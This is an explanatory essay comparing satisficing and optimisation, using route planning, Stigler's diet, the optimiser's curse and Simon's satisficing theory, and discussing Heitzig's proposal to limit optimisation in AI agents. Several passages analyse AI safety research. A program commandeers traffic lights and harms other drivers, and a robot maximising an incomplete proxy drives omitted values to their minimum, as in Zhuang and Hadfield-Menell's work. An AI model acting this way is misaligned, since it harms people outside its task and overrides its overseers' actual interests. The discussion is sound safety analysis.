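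On a fixed map, finding the best route can take less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so accepting a worse one would save almost no computing time. Bast and colleagues write that methods for road networks no longer need to be compared on solution quality, because all the leading ones are provably exact.

An exact route is the best one according to the map's data, but another route may be quicker in real traffic. The European test map, for example, sorts roads into 13 categories and gives every road in a category the same average speed.

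### Routes within a ratio of the best

Exact search can take too long for harder problems, such as planning long sequences of moves. *Weighted A\** saves work by giving the estimate, h, more influence. It scans junctions in order of g + w·h, where w is above 1, and guarantees a route at most w times as long as the best one.

With w = 2, the commuter's program scans home, E, D and C. By then it has found a 36-minute route to work, and F has a higher score of 14 + 2 × 12 = 38, so the program stops and returns route C. The guarantee allows up to 60 minutes, twice the best time, but route C is only 20% slower than route A.

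The proof of the guarantee is short. Suppose the program stops with a route of cost c, while the best route costs C\*. If it had not already found the best route, some junction n on that route is still waiting. As long as the program rescans junctions whenever it finds a quicker way to them, we can choose n so that g(n) is the true shortest time from home. The program chose the destination ahead of n, so

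c ≤ g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w·C\*.

The last step holds because h never exceeds the true remaining time. A program can therefore guarantee that its route is within a fixed ratio of the optimum without finding the optimum. It still needs information about unexplored routes, which the lower bounds provide.

*Focal search* gives the same guarantee but leaves the designer more freedom. Let f_min be the smallest value of g + h among the waiting junctions. No route can cost less than f_min, so the program may scan any waiting junction whose g + h is at most w·f_min. It can choose among these by a second criterion, such as the fewest turns remaining. The guarantee holds because the route found costs at most w·f_min and f_min is at most C\*, as *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) explains.

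*Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) adds a random choice at each step. With probability p, the program uses the second criterion to pick the next junction. Otherwise it scans the junction with the lowest g + h, which can raise f_min and so make more junctions eligible. If p is zero, the program scans junctions in the same order as A\*.

All these programs search for an approximate global optimum, so Heitzig's ban applies to them even when, as here, they return a route that is clearly not the best.

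### Any route under a fixed cost

A customer with 500 dollars to spend can't easily use weighted A\*, because working out which w corresponds to 500 dollars requires knowing the cheapest fare. Stern, Puzis and Felner (2011), in *Potential Search*, therefore define a separate task, the *bounded-cost search problem*, which is to find a path from a start to a goal whose cost is at most a given constant C. In their example, a customer of an online travel agency must arrive in time for a meeting. The customer doesn't care whether an earlier arrival was possible, and the agency wants to answer quickly.

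The program first scans the junctions most likely to lead to a route costing no more than C. Suppose C is 120. Junction a cost 100 to reach and has an estimated remaining cost of 3, while junction b cost 10 to reach and has an estimated remaining cost of 90. A search for the best route would try b first, because its estimated total is 100, compared with 103 for a. But the true remaining cost from a could be more than six times the estimate without taking the route over 120, while from b it could be only about 1.2 times the estimate. If errors grow in proportion to the estimate, a is the better choice, and the program ranks junctions by h/(C − g), smallest first, where g is the cost so far and h is the estimated remaining cost.

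If the errors instead have the same typical size everywhere, the program should compare junctions by their remaining slack, which is 17 at a and 20 at b. Stern and colleagues prove that the right order in this case is the order A\* uses. A satisficing program and an optimising one would then explore the same junctions in the same order, and only their stopping rules could differ.

With a 40-minute limit and the h/(C − g) ranking, the commuter's program scans home, E, D and C, finds the 36-minute route and stops. Weighted A\* with w = 2 scanned the same junctions and returned the same route, but it guaranteed a route that takes at most twice the best time, whereas this program guarantees one that takes at most 40 minutes.

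Stern and colleagues tested the method on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame until they are in order. They found the fewest moves needed to solve each of 75 puzzles, then set the limit at various multiples of that number. They set w in Weighted A\* to the same multiple. The table gives the average number of positions each program explored.

| Limit as a multiple of the best | Bounded-cost search | Weighted A\* |
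|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2,048,601 | 2,555,737 |
| 1.1 | 258,883 | 1,648,738 |
| 1.2 | 78,949 | 819,627 |
| 1.5 | 18,394 | 124,619 |
| 1.9 | 10,559 | 40,782 |

Allowing 10% more moves than the minimum reduced the bounded-cost search's work by a factor of about eight. In each row, both programs had to meet the same standard, and bounded-cost search did less work. Weighted A\* usually finds solutions much better than its guarantee requires, which takes extra search. Some versions of the older methods beat bounded-cost search at particular limits, but a user would have to know the optimum to choose the right version, whereas bounded-cost search requires only the limit.

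A series of satisficing searches becomes an exact optimisation if the limit is tightened after each success. Stern and colleagues lower it just enough to exclude the solution found, then search again. When a search fails, the last solution is optimal. If times are in whole minutes, the commuter's program would find C at 36 minutes under a limit of 40, then A at 30 under a limit of 35. A search with a limit of 29 would then fail, proving that A is the best route.

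### Limits on price and time together

The flight customer in Heitzig's example has a price limit and a time limit, and adding the second limit can make the problem much harder. Suppose a journey has four sections, each with a choice between a toll road and a free road. The toll roads cost 3, 5, 6 and 8 dollars and take almost no time. The free roads take 3, 5, 6 and 8 minutes.

Whatever the driver chooses, her dollars and minutes add up to 22, so a route within 11 dollars and 11 minutes must use exactly 11 of each. To find one, she has to divide the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 into two groups with equal sums, which she can do by paying 3 and 8 dollars and spending 5 and 6 minutes. Deciding whether such a division exists for a given list of whole numbers is the *partition problem*, which the computer scientist Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. A program that could always decide quickly whether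 some route meets two limits could also solve the partition problem quickly.

Minimising time alone is trivial on the same roads, because the driver just takes every toll road. So satisficing on two measures can be harder than optimising on one. Satisficing on a single measure can't be harder than optimising on that measure, since anyone who finds the minimum can compare it with the limit. Similarly, finding the cheapest route within a time limit is at least as hard as finding a route that meets limits on both time and price, because anyone who finds the cheapest route can compare its price with the price limit.

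The difficulty arises only when the numbers are large or finely graded. If prices are in whole dollars and the budget is $500, a program can record the shortest time to each junction for every amount from $0 to $500. This takes only 501 entries per junction, so an ordinary flight search need not be difficult.

Another approach is to collect every route that no other route beats on both measures, known as the *Pareto set*, and let the user choose. Bast and colleagues warn that this set can grow exponentially even with two measures. If the tolls in the example were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination would have a different price, and any cheaper one would be slower. With twenty sections, the set would contain more than a million routes.

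They call minimising a weighted sum of the two measures a reasonable alternative, but this would not find the driver's 11-dollar route. If money counts for more than time, the route with the lowest sum takes every free road, and if time counts for more, it takes every toll road. If they count equally, all routes tie.

### Meeting a threshold in a game

In some games, satisficing does have a large advantage over a standard way of optimising. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, study games in which two players move a token around a network forever. Each move has a whole-number cost, and one player wants the total to be low while the other wants it to be high. Later costs count for less. With discount factor d, costs w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on give the total

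w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + …

The optimisation problem is to find the total that results when both players play as well as possible. The *satisficing problem* is to decide whether one player has a strategy that keeps the total on the side of a threshold v which that player wants, whatever the opponent does. For the minimising player, this could mean keeping energy use within a battery's capacity, without having to make it as low as possible.

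The standard optimising method is *value iteration*. It computes the best result for a game of one move, uses that to solve a game of two moves, and continues until it can identify the limit. Bansal and colleagues prove that this can take a number of rounds proportional to |V|, the number of positions. Each round goes through all |E| possible moves, so the work grows like |V|·|E|, or |V|²·|E| if one also counts the cost of handling increasingly long numbers. Stopping early, once the threshold is clearly above or below the possible values, doesn't improve the worst case, because when the threshold is close to the optimum the program must run almost as long as it would to optimise.

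The faster method never computes the optimum. Suppose d is 2, each cost is a whole number from −5 to 5, and the minimising player wants a total of at most zero. A machine starts at zero and, at each move, doubles its number and adds the new cost. If the number exceeds 5, the player has lost, because even an endless run of −5s could not bring the total back down to zero. If it falls to −5 or lower, the player has won, because even an endless run of 5s could not push the total above zero. That leaves only ten whole numbers, so the program can check every combination of position and number to find out whether the player can always avoid losing.

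The running time then grows like (|V| + |E|)·μ·n, where μ is the largest cost and n is the length of the threshold written in a suitable form, so it is linear in the size of the game. The method works only if the discount factor is a whole number, because otherwise the machine's numbers would not stay whole. Its running time also grows in proportion to μ, whereas that of value iteration depends on μ only through its logarithm.

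In tests on about 290 games, the largest with more than 50,000 positions, value iteration solved only games with fewer than 200 positions. The threshold method solved much larger ones, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to their size. Bansal and colleagues assigned the costs at random, so games from real applications might give different results. The proof and the tests compare satisficing only with value iteration, so they don't show that every optimising method must be slower.

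Their method can also accommodate a further condition on the course of play, such as visiting a certain place again and again. Earlier work had shown that optimisation can't be extended this way, except for very simple conditions.

### Locally optimal alternative routes

Navigation programs often show several routes, although only one may be the quickest. In *Defining and Computing Alternative Routes in Road Networks* (2010), Dees, Geisberger and colleagues point out that a driver may have preferences the program doesn't know about, and that routes differ in tolls, scenery, fuel use and the risk of traffic jams. They also note that computing the best set of alternatives is NP-hard in general.

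Abraham, Delling and colleagues (2010) set three conditions for a reasonable alternative route. It must differ substantially from the shortest route, not be much longer, and be *locally optimal*. A route is locally optimal if every part of it up to a certain length is a shortest path, so the driver makes no pointless detours. This fits the general definition of a local optimum if a small change means replacing one part of the route, up to that length, with another way between the same two points.

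Suppose the commuter's program checks every part of a route that takes up to 20 minutes. Route B is the second fastest but fails, because continuing past turn-off A to use B takes 16 minutes from that point, while turning off at A takes 12. Route C passes because its only inefficient part, the 25-minute turn-off, is too long for the test. Route F takes an hour but passes for the same reason, so the program also needs a limit on total length. If it allows alternatives up to 25% slower than the best route, it will offer C alongside A.

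If the program checks parts of up to 25 minutes, C fails too, because the driver could get from turn-off C to work in 19 minutes via A.

There can be exponentially many acceptable alternatives, so Abraham and colleagues limit the search to *single-via paths*. The program picks an intermediate point and joins the shortest route from the start to that point with the shortest route from there to the destination. Picking a point halfway along C's turn-off gives route C. Route C is slower than the best route, but the program finds it by solving two optimisation problems exactly.

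Locally optimal routes also help researchers predict which roads people will take. *Locally Optimal Routes for Route Choice Sets* (2019) explains that such routes arise when travellers choose sensibly over short distances while unknown factors influence the overall route.

### Showing a route and acting on it

Heitzig objected more to a program that books the cheapest flight without anyone checking it than to one that only shows it. The cheapest flight might be on a single-propeller plane that has no seat belts and that the passenger has to fly, so he preferred a program that stays within the customer's own limits.

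Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction between a *tool* and an *agent* in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, ignore it or change the settings. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought developers might be able to build very capable AI as a tool and so avoid many of the dangers of an agent.

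Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI, replied the same year that this would not be a simple solution. People can judge driving directions fairly easily, but they may be unable to foresee the consequences of a complex plan from a much more capable system. Someone would also still have to specify what makes one plan better than another, which is the problem that makes an agent dangerous.

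The two positions are compatible for route planning. The program can run the same search whether it displays the result or acts on it, but displaying the result lets a person notice what the score left out. A customer who sees the propeller plane at the top of the list will probably choose another flight. If the program books automatically, the list of requirements has to rule out the propeller plane beforehand.

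Limits on price, duration and equipment help only if they cover everything the customer needs. If the customer asks for seat belts but forgets to ask for a pilot, a propeller plane with seat belts and no pilot is acceptable. A program that books the cheapest acceptable flight will choose that plane whenever it costs least. A program that books the first acceptable flight it finds will choose that plane only if it comes up first, so the risk is usually smaller but not zero.

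A route planner chooses among the roads on its map and can't change them, but a program that acts may have more options. Suppose the commuter's program could control the traffic lights and shorten her trip by holding up everyone else. If it minimised her travel time, it would do so whenever that saved her a minute. A satisficing program that only had to get her to work within 40 minutes could take route C and leave the lights alone. But if roadworks made every route take longer than 40 minutes, it would also change the lights, because nothing else could meet the limit.

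## What an improving estimate does and does not show

The commenter on Heitzig's post thought that improving an estimate of the cheapest flight was already optimising. That estimate could be a program's estimate of how low the best fare might be, or of what each flight will cost. Both can improve without making the traveller better off.

### Closing in on the best value

Suppose the commuter's program runs an *anytime* search, meaning she can interrupt it whenever she likes and take the best route found so far. The program also reports a lower bound, a time that no route can beat. The gap is the best route's time minus this lower bound.

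| Report | Best route so far | Lower bound | Gap | Slower than the best by at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, 45 minutes | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | D, 41 minutes | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| 3 | C, 36 minutes | 30 | 6 | 20% |

The gap shrinks by 14 minutes between the first and third reports. Nine of those minutes come from better routes and five from a better bound. The falling times alone show only that each earlier route was not the best, since the sequence 45, 41, 36 could occur whether the best route took 35 minutes or 10.

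After the third report, the commuter still can't tell whether any route is faster than C. If the program then finds A at 30 minutes, A's time equals the lower bound, so A is certainly optimal. If C had been the best route, the program would have had to raise the lower bound to 36 minutes to prove it, and she would have driven C however long the proof took.

With a 40-minute limit, she can stop at the third report and ignore the bound. But a satisficer needs the bound if the limit may be too strict for any route to meet. With a 28-minute limit, she should stop looking once she has the third report, because its bound shows that no route can take less than 30 minutes.

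The commenter was therefore partly right. A program that keeps replacing its cheapest fare with a cheaper one does lower its upper estimate of the minimum. But without a lower bound, nobody can say how close that estimate is to the minimum. Proving how close it is can take longer than finding the fare. A reader of a post by Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, used to work on optimisation problems with whole-number variables, and recalled that finding a nearly optimal solution is often orders of magnitude faster than proving optimality.

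### Stigler's diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published a calculation of the cheapest diet that would keep a man adequately fed for a year. He chose from 77 foods to meet nine requirements for calories and nutrients. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* recounts that he regretted that there seemed to be no direct method for minimising a linear function under linear conditions. He used his own method, which was partly trial and error, and found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

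The mathematician George Dantzig invented such a method, the *simplex method*, two years later. In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested it on Stigler's data. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) says that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 days of labour in total to find the optimum, $39.69. *History of the Diet Problem* gives the same two figures. Stigler's estimate was 24 cents, or 0.6%, above this minimum.

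He had not claimed to have the cheapest diet, though he had given good reasons for thinking that the cost could not fall much further. The clerks' work saved very little money, but it proved that no diet was cheaper than the one they found.

A smaller problem shows where such a proof comes from. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy and 8 of protein a day. A portion of flour costs 10 cents and contains 2 units of energy and 1 of protein. A portion of beans costs 14 cents and contains 1 unit of energy and 2 of protein. Four portions of flour and two of beans cost 68 cents and meet both needs exactly.

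To prove that no adequate diet is cheaper, we price the nutrients themselves at 2 cents for a unit of energy and 6 cents for a unit of protein. At these prices, a portion of flour contains nutrients worth 2 × 2 + 6 = 10 cents, and a portion of beans contains nutrients worth 2 + 2 × 6 = 14 cents. Neither food sells for less than its nutrients are worth. Any adequate diet contains nutrients worth at least 10 × 2 + 8 × 6 = 68 cents, so it must cost at least that much.

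Other prices also give valid lower bounds, provided that at those prices no food's contents are worth more than the food costs. With energy at 1 cent instead of 2, the bound is only 58 cents. By the *duality theorem* of linear programming, if an optimum exists, some set of prices gives a bound equal to it. When the simplex method stops at an optimum, its final calculations supply these prices, so anyone can check the answer without repeating the search.

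### The optimiser's curse

So far the travel times and food prices have been known, but usually they are predictions. Picking the option with the best prediction creates a bias even if the predictions are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who does this should expect to be disappointed, because an option is more likely to be picked if the error in its estimate makes it look better than it is.

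Suppose ten routes each take 40 minutes, and the program's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Each prediction is right on average, but the lowest of the ten averages about 32.3 minutes. The commuter who takes the route with the lowest prediction therefore arrives, on average, nearly eight minutes later than predicted.

Satisficing reduces the disappointment here without removing it. If she checks the routes one at a time and accepts the first with a prediction of 38 minutes or less, the accepted prediction averages about 34.7. She is still 5.3 minutes too hopeful, because her test also favours routes with flattering errors. (About 1.5% of the time no route passes.)

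The advantage grows with the number of options. With a hundred routes, the lowest prediction averages about 27.5 minutes, while the first acceptable one still averages 34.7. But the advantage depends on the standard being fairly easy to meet. If she insists on 32 minutes or less, there is only about a 43% chance that any of ten routes will pass. When one does, the prediction she accepts averages 29.9 minutes, and she is more disappointed than the maximiser.

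Someone who only wants an improvement has the same problem. Suppose the commuter knows from experience that her usual road takes 40 minutes, and she switches to the first alternative with a lower prediction. That prediction averages 36 minutes, so she expects to save four minutes but saves none. Heitzig's condition r(s′) > r(s) concerns the true scores, and an agent that knows only estimates can repeatedly appear to satisfy it without improving anything.

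Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The commuter in the example loses nothing by taking the route with the lowest prediction, since all ten routes are equally fast. She goes wrong only if she relies on the prediction, for instance by leaving home later. Gelman had studied the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper on decision trees, where a person learns which situation she is in and then chooses between two options. If she picks the better-looking option in each situation and averages the predictions, she overestimates the value of the whole tree. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors, because choosing the better-looking option biases every prediction upward.

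The bias can persist even when the choice is almost always right. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values spaced Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) explain in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* that their original figures for the disappointment were too low.

| Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment, as first published | Corrected |
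|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

#### Correcting the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. Before looking at the predictions, the decision-maker writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each prediction, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a prediction y has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

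m + (y − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The correction moves every prediction towards m, and moves it further when the predictions are less reliable. If the commuter knew that all ten routes take the same 40 minutes, τ would be zero and every corrected estimate would be 40. Suppose instead that true times vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as that of the prediction error. The fraction is then one half, so a prediction of 30 minutes becomes 35. The lowest of the ten predictions now averages 29.1 minutes. The route it belongs to takes 34.6 minutes on average, and its corrected estimate also averages 34.6. The correction therefore removes the disappointment on average, but she still takes the route with the lowest number.

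When all predictions are equally reliable, the correction changes the travel time she expects but not which route she picks. When some predictions are more reliable than others, it can also change her choice. Suppose one route has a prediction of 32 minutes with an error of 10, and another has 34 with an error of 2. With the same prior, the corrected estimates are 38.4 and 34.8 minutes, so the second route is the better choice.

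The correction depends on how accurate the prior is. If the commuter puts m at 35 when routes average 40, she will keep being disappointed. Practical versions try to limit this dependence. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their method, which they evaluated at Meta, reduced the bias more than existing methods even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

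The optimiser's curse is more a reason to distrust the winner's estimated value than to stop optimising. It's also a reason to be careful with the word "optimal". Jessica objects to computer scientists who try several settings of a model on one sample and call the best performer optimal, because another sample would produce a different winner. If ten routes were equally fast, each new set of predictions would make a different road look "optimal".

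### When the objective leaves something out

Dantzig had both a bad estimate and a bad objective when he tried to plan his own meals. In the early 1950s, he used a computer at the RAND Corporation to choose, from more than 500 foods, the diet that would make him feel fullest on under 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because one wrong entry in his data source listed vinegar as containing no water.

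Dantzig removed vinegar, and the computer's next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The data on the cubes may well have been fine, but the official nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because, as his doctor explained, most people have the sense not to eat too much. After Dantzig capped the cubes at three, the next menu contained two pounds of bran, and after he capped the bran, the next contained two pounds of molasses. His wife then put him on her own diet, which used some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

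A Bayesian correction would have helped with the vinegar, but it can't help with the salt, because no improvement in the estimate of fullness would add salt to the objective.

#### A model of omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case. A person cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can have at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then raises this *proxy* step by step, bringing its value arbitrarily close to the maximum.

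If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their example is a program that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

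Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The program raises the first pair equally, lowers the second pair equally and wastes nothing.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Proxy | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

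At first both the proxy score and true utility rise, because revenue and engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity yields a lot of both. Past a proxy score of 10, true utility falls. It drops by almost two points as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points, and at the maximum proxy score the designer is worse off than at the start.

A commenter on Heitzig's forum post suggested giving an agent conflicting goals with diminishing returns, so that it would settle at a balance between them. Heitzig cited the graph of this example and replied that an agent will still exploit whatever its objective omits, however much the goals in it conflict. He added that an agent that aimed only for a score of, say, 6 would exploit the omissions less, and actual utility would be much higher. The numbers above are consistent with this, since utility is 18.8 when the program stops at 6 and 14.1 when it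 maximises.

#### What the argument assumes

Many states reach the target, however, and Heitzig's conclusion depends on which one the agent chooses. If revenue is 6 and everything else is zero, the proxy and true utility are both 6, and that utility is far below what the maximiser achieves. Both this state and the good one pass the satisficing test. The moderate target preserves value only if the agent stays close to the starting point and doesn't waste what the objective leaves out.

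Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this point. If the robot may waste resources, it could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only way to guard against the worst case is to switch it off at once. They therefore consider an *efficient* robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something in the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, then every increase in the proxy within some region around the starting state also increases true utility. The size of that region depends on the attributes that the proxy omits.

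The target also has to be low enough. In the table, stopping at 14 returns utility to its initial level, and any higher target leaves it lower than it started. To find the best target, 10, the designer would have to know how much diversity and well-being matter, which the proxy leaves out. A cautious target is easier to choose, though it gives up some of the gain. The starting state has to be worth preserving too, because if diversity and well-being were already at zero, the program could not reduce them further.

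Their main theorem is that maximising an incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level. It requires that utility and resource use both rise continuously with every attribute. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must also make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) Finally, the minimum value of some attribute the proxy omits must be low enough.

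The proof takes the acceptable states, those with utility of at least u, and finds the one with the highest proxy score. From there, if the floor is low enough, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further and raise one in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so a robot that maximises the proxy must end up in an unacceptable state.

The floor matters a good deal in ordinary cases. Aviation rules keep scheduled flights above a certain level of safety, so a program that minimises the fare will probably choose a less comfortable trip with a long wait in Frankfurt. Without such rules, it might well choose Heitzig's propeller plane.

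The robot in this model also makes repeated improvements rather than jumping to the optimum, and it causes harm by continuing for too long. A rule that forbade searching for a global maximum but allowed unlimited improvements would not prevent that harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting optimisation power to protect against badly specified objectives, but the remedies they work out are different.

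One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Another is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. With both remedies, and under some further assumptions about the shapes of utility and the constraint, the process converges to the person's true optimum. At each stage she names the attribute that yields the most utility per unit of resources and the one that yields the least, and the robot trades one for the other until all of them yield the same. In the example this happens when all four attributes equal 5. So optimisation can be safe within the model, but only if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit this is hard to arrange when nobody can list them all.

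### Where an objective is good enough to optimise

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discusses the minimum-cost diet in his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026). The diet feeds an adult for under $40 a year on flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. Reboot's review, *How We Became (Ir)rational*, describes it as one of the book's cases in which mathematical reasoning both triumphs and fails. Recht told the BCG Henderson Institute, in *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, that "you wouldn't call that a diet", and that it is very hard to write down all the rules one wants to capture.

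The list with evaporated milk is Stigler's, and the exact optimum has beef liver instead. This makes the example more useful here, since the near-best diet is about as unappetising as the best one. Accepting a cost 0.6% above the minimum doesn't make the diet taste better if taste isn't in the model. Stigler complained that officials recommended low-cost diets that cost twice as much as his, and much of the extra money probably went on things his model ignored.

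In *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, the political scientist Henry Farrell explains Recht's view that optimisation methods have a "sweet spot". The leading example is chip design. Engineers simplified the problem by building circuits from standard cells, then used *simulated annealing*, a search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a poor local optimum. The resulting faster chips could run more demanding searches, which helped engineers design still faster chips. Recht says this worked because a chip, unlike a society, is sealed off and perfectly controlled.

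The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho draws a similar boundary in his review, *The Irrational Decision by Recht*. In his view, optimisation suits problems where people can precisely specify and measure the objective, and where uncertainty is low enough that there is one clear best answer. He thinks people often fool themselves about both conditions, by treating an incorrect proxy as the perfect objective and by ignoring how much they don't know. These are the omitted attribute and the optimiser's curse again, though Cho doesn't use either name.

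However, a clear objective is not enough for exact optimisation. Developers of compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine, can measure speed, memory and power use very well. They still rely mostly on rules of thumb, because programmers won't wait for a search over every possible translation. Exact optimisation also does not require a unique optimum. If two routes to work were equally fast, the commuter would have no reason to stop using a route planner.

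Recht doubts optimisation most for decisions on which people disagree. Farrell quotes him as saying that once we can't agree on a cost function, it isn't clear what the machinery of optimisation gains us, and that nobody can optimise a trade-off. Farrell's example is a town that must choose between a playground and a fire station. A program can maximise a weighted sum of the two benefits, but then the residents will argue about the weights. Satisficing would ease the dispute only if they could agree on a minimum for each and the budget covered both. If it covered only one, they would have to decide which minimum to give up, and a satisficing rule doesn't specify which.

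## Satisficing and the objection that it wastes value

Herbert Simon, the social scientist who developed the theory of satisficing, traced it to a dispute he came across in 1934–35 while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalls that the two agencies in charge seemed to agree on their aims but argued constantly about how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising children's play. His economics books suggested moving money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. The officials couldn't do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

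### Taking the first acceptable option

Economists usually assumed that a rational person knows every option, can work out what would follow from each, and picks the one she ranks highest. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed a simpler procedure in which the person sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. For example, a seller who would be content with $15,000 for her house accepts the first offer of at least that much. She doesn't need to know how many other offers will come or how high they will be.

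Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ different sequences. A player looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when acceptable options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A commuter who insists on a 25-minute trip will find nothing acceptable among her six routes, so she may eventually settle for half an hour. Or she could keep her standard and look for other options, such as a train. In Simon's terms, the more a person widens the search instead of lowering the standard, the more persistent they are.

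He also allowed a separate level for each thing a person cares about. Someone comparing jobs can set one minimum for salary and another for climate without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Heitzig's flight customer satisfices in this way.

The 1955 paper does not use the word "satisficing". According to *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Simon introduced it the following year in a paper showing how an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive by following such a rule.

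*Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) implements the model as a program and compares it with hill climbing in simulated companies. A hill-climbing manager accepts only improvements, so her aspiration level is always a gain of more than zero. Satisficing managers adjust both their aspiration level and the number of options they examine. When these managers' decisions depended heavily on one another, their aspiration levels swung widely and sometimes fell below zero, so that they would accept a loss. They also searched so intensely that they could have destabilised the company. A satisficer who can adjust her aspiration level is therefore not always more cautious than a hill climber.

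In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. A decision-maker can find the optimum for a simplified world, or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He had worked with three colleagues on an example of the first, in which a factory with changing orders can either keep adjusting its workforce or hold extra stock. Finding the cheapest plan is usually very hard. But if every cost follows a quadratic formula, the best rule is linear and easy to compute, and the planner needs only the average forecast of sales, not the probability of every possible level. If the real costs are only roughly quadratic, the rule is at best satisfactory for the real factory.

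By this definition, a program that finds the exact best route on a map also satisfices, because the map simplifies the roads. Heitzig would call the same program an optimiser. He classifies a program by what it searches for, while Simon asked how good the answer is in the real world. Simon thought neither way of satisficing was better in general, so his theory doesn't support a ban on searching for optima.

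### When more searching is not worth it

An optimiser who has to pay to look at each option will also stop before she has seen them all. The economist George Stigler analysed this case in 1961, using the example of someone buying a second-hand car. The buyer should keep looking as long as another look is likely to save more than it costs.

Suppose a traveller checks airline websites one at a time. Each shows a fare between $300 and $500, with every amount equally likely, and each check takes $4 worth of her time. She can always go back to the lowest fare she has seen. If that fare is R, the next website beats it with probability (R − 300)/200, and when it does, the average saving is (R − 300)/2. The expected saving from one more check is the product of the two:

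(R − 300)² / 400.

If the fare is $350, the expected saving from another check is $6.25, so the check is worth its $4 cost. At $330 the expected saving is only $2.25, so she should buy. The saving equals the cost at $340, which is her *reservation value*. She should buy at the first fare she sees at or below it.

| Cost of one check | Reservation value | Average number of checks | Average fare paid | Fare plus cost of checking |
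|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $320 | 10 | $310 | $320 |
| $4 | $340 | 5 | $320 | $340 |
| $25 | $400 | 2 | $350 | $400 |

The reservation value matches the last column in every row because a traveller who holds that fare is indifferent between buying now and starting the search again. Simon had already derived this condition for the house seller in an appendix to his 1955 paper, where he showed that the lowest price she should accept today equals what she can expect to get if she waits.

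Suppose a second traveller has a travel allowance of $340 and buys the first ticket it covers. She and the optimiser check the same websites, stop at the same point and buy the same ticket, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But if a new browser cuts the cost of a check to $1, the optimiser will buy only at $320 or less, while the satisficer will still buy at $340. If all fares rise by $100, the optimiser's reservation value rises to $440, but the satisficer can't buy a ticket until somebody increases her allowance.

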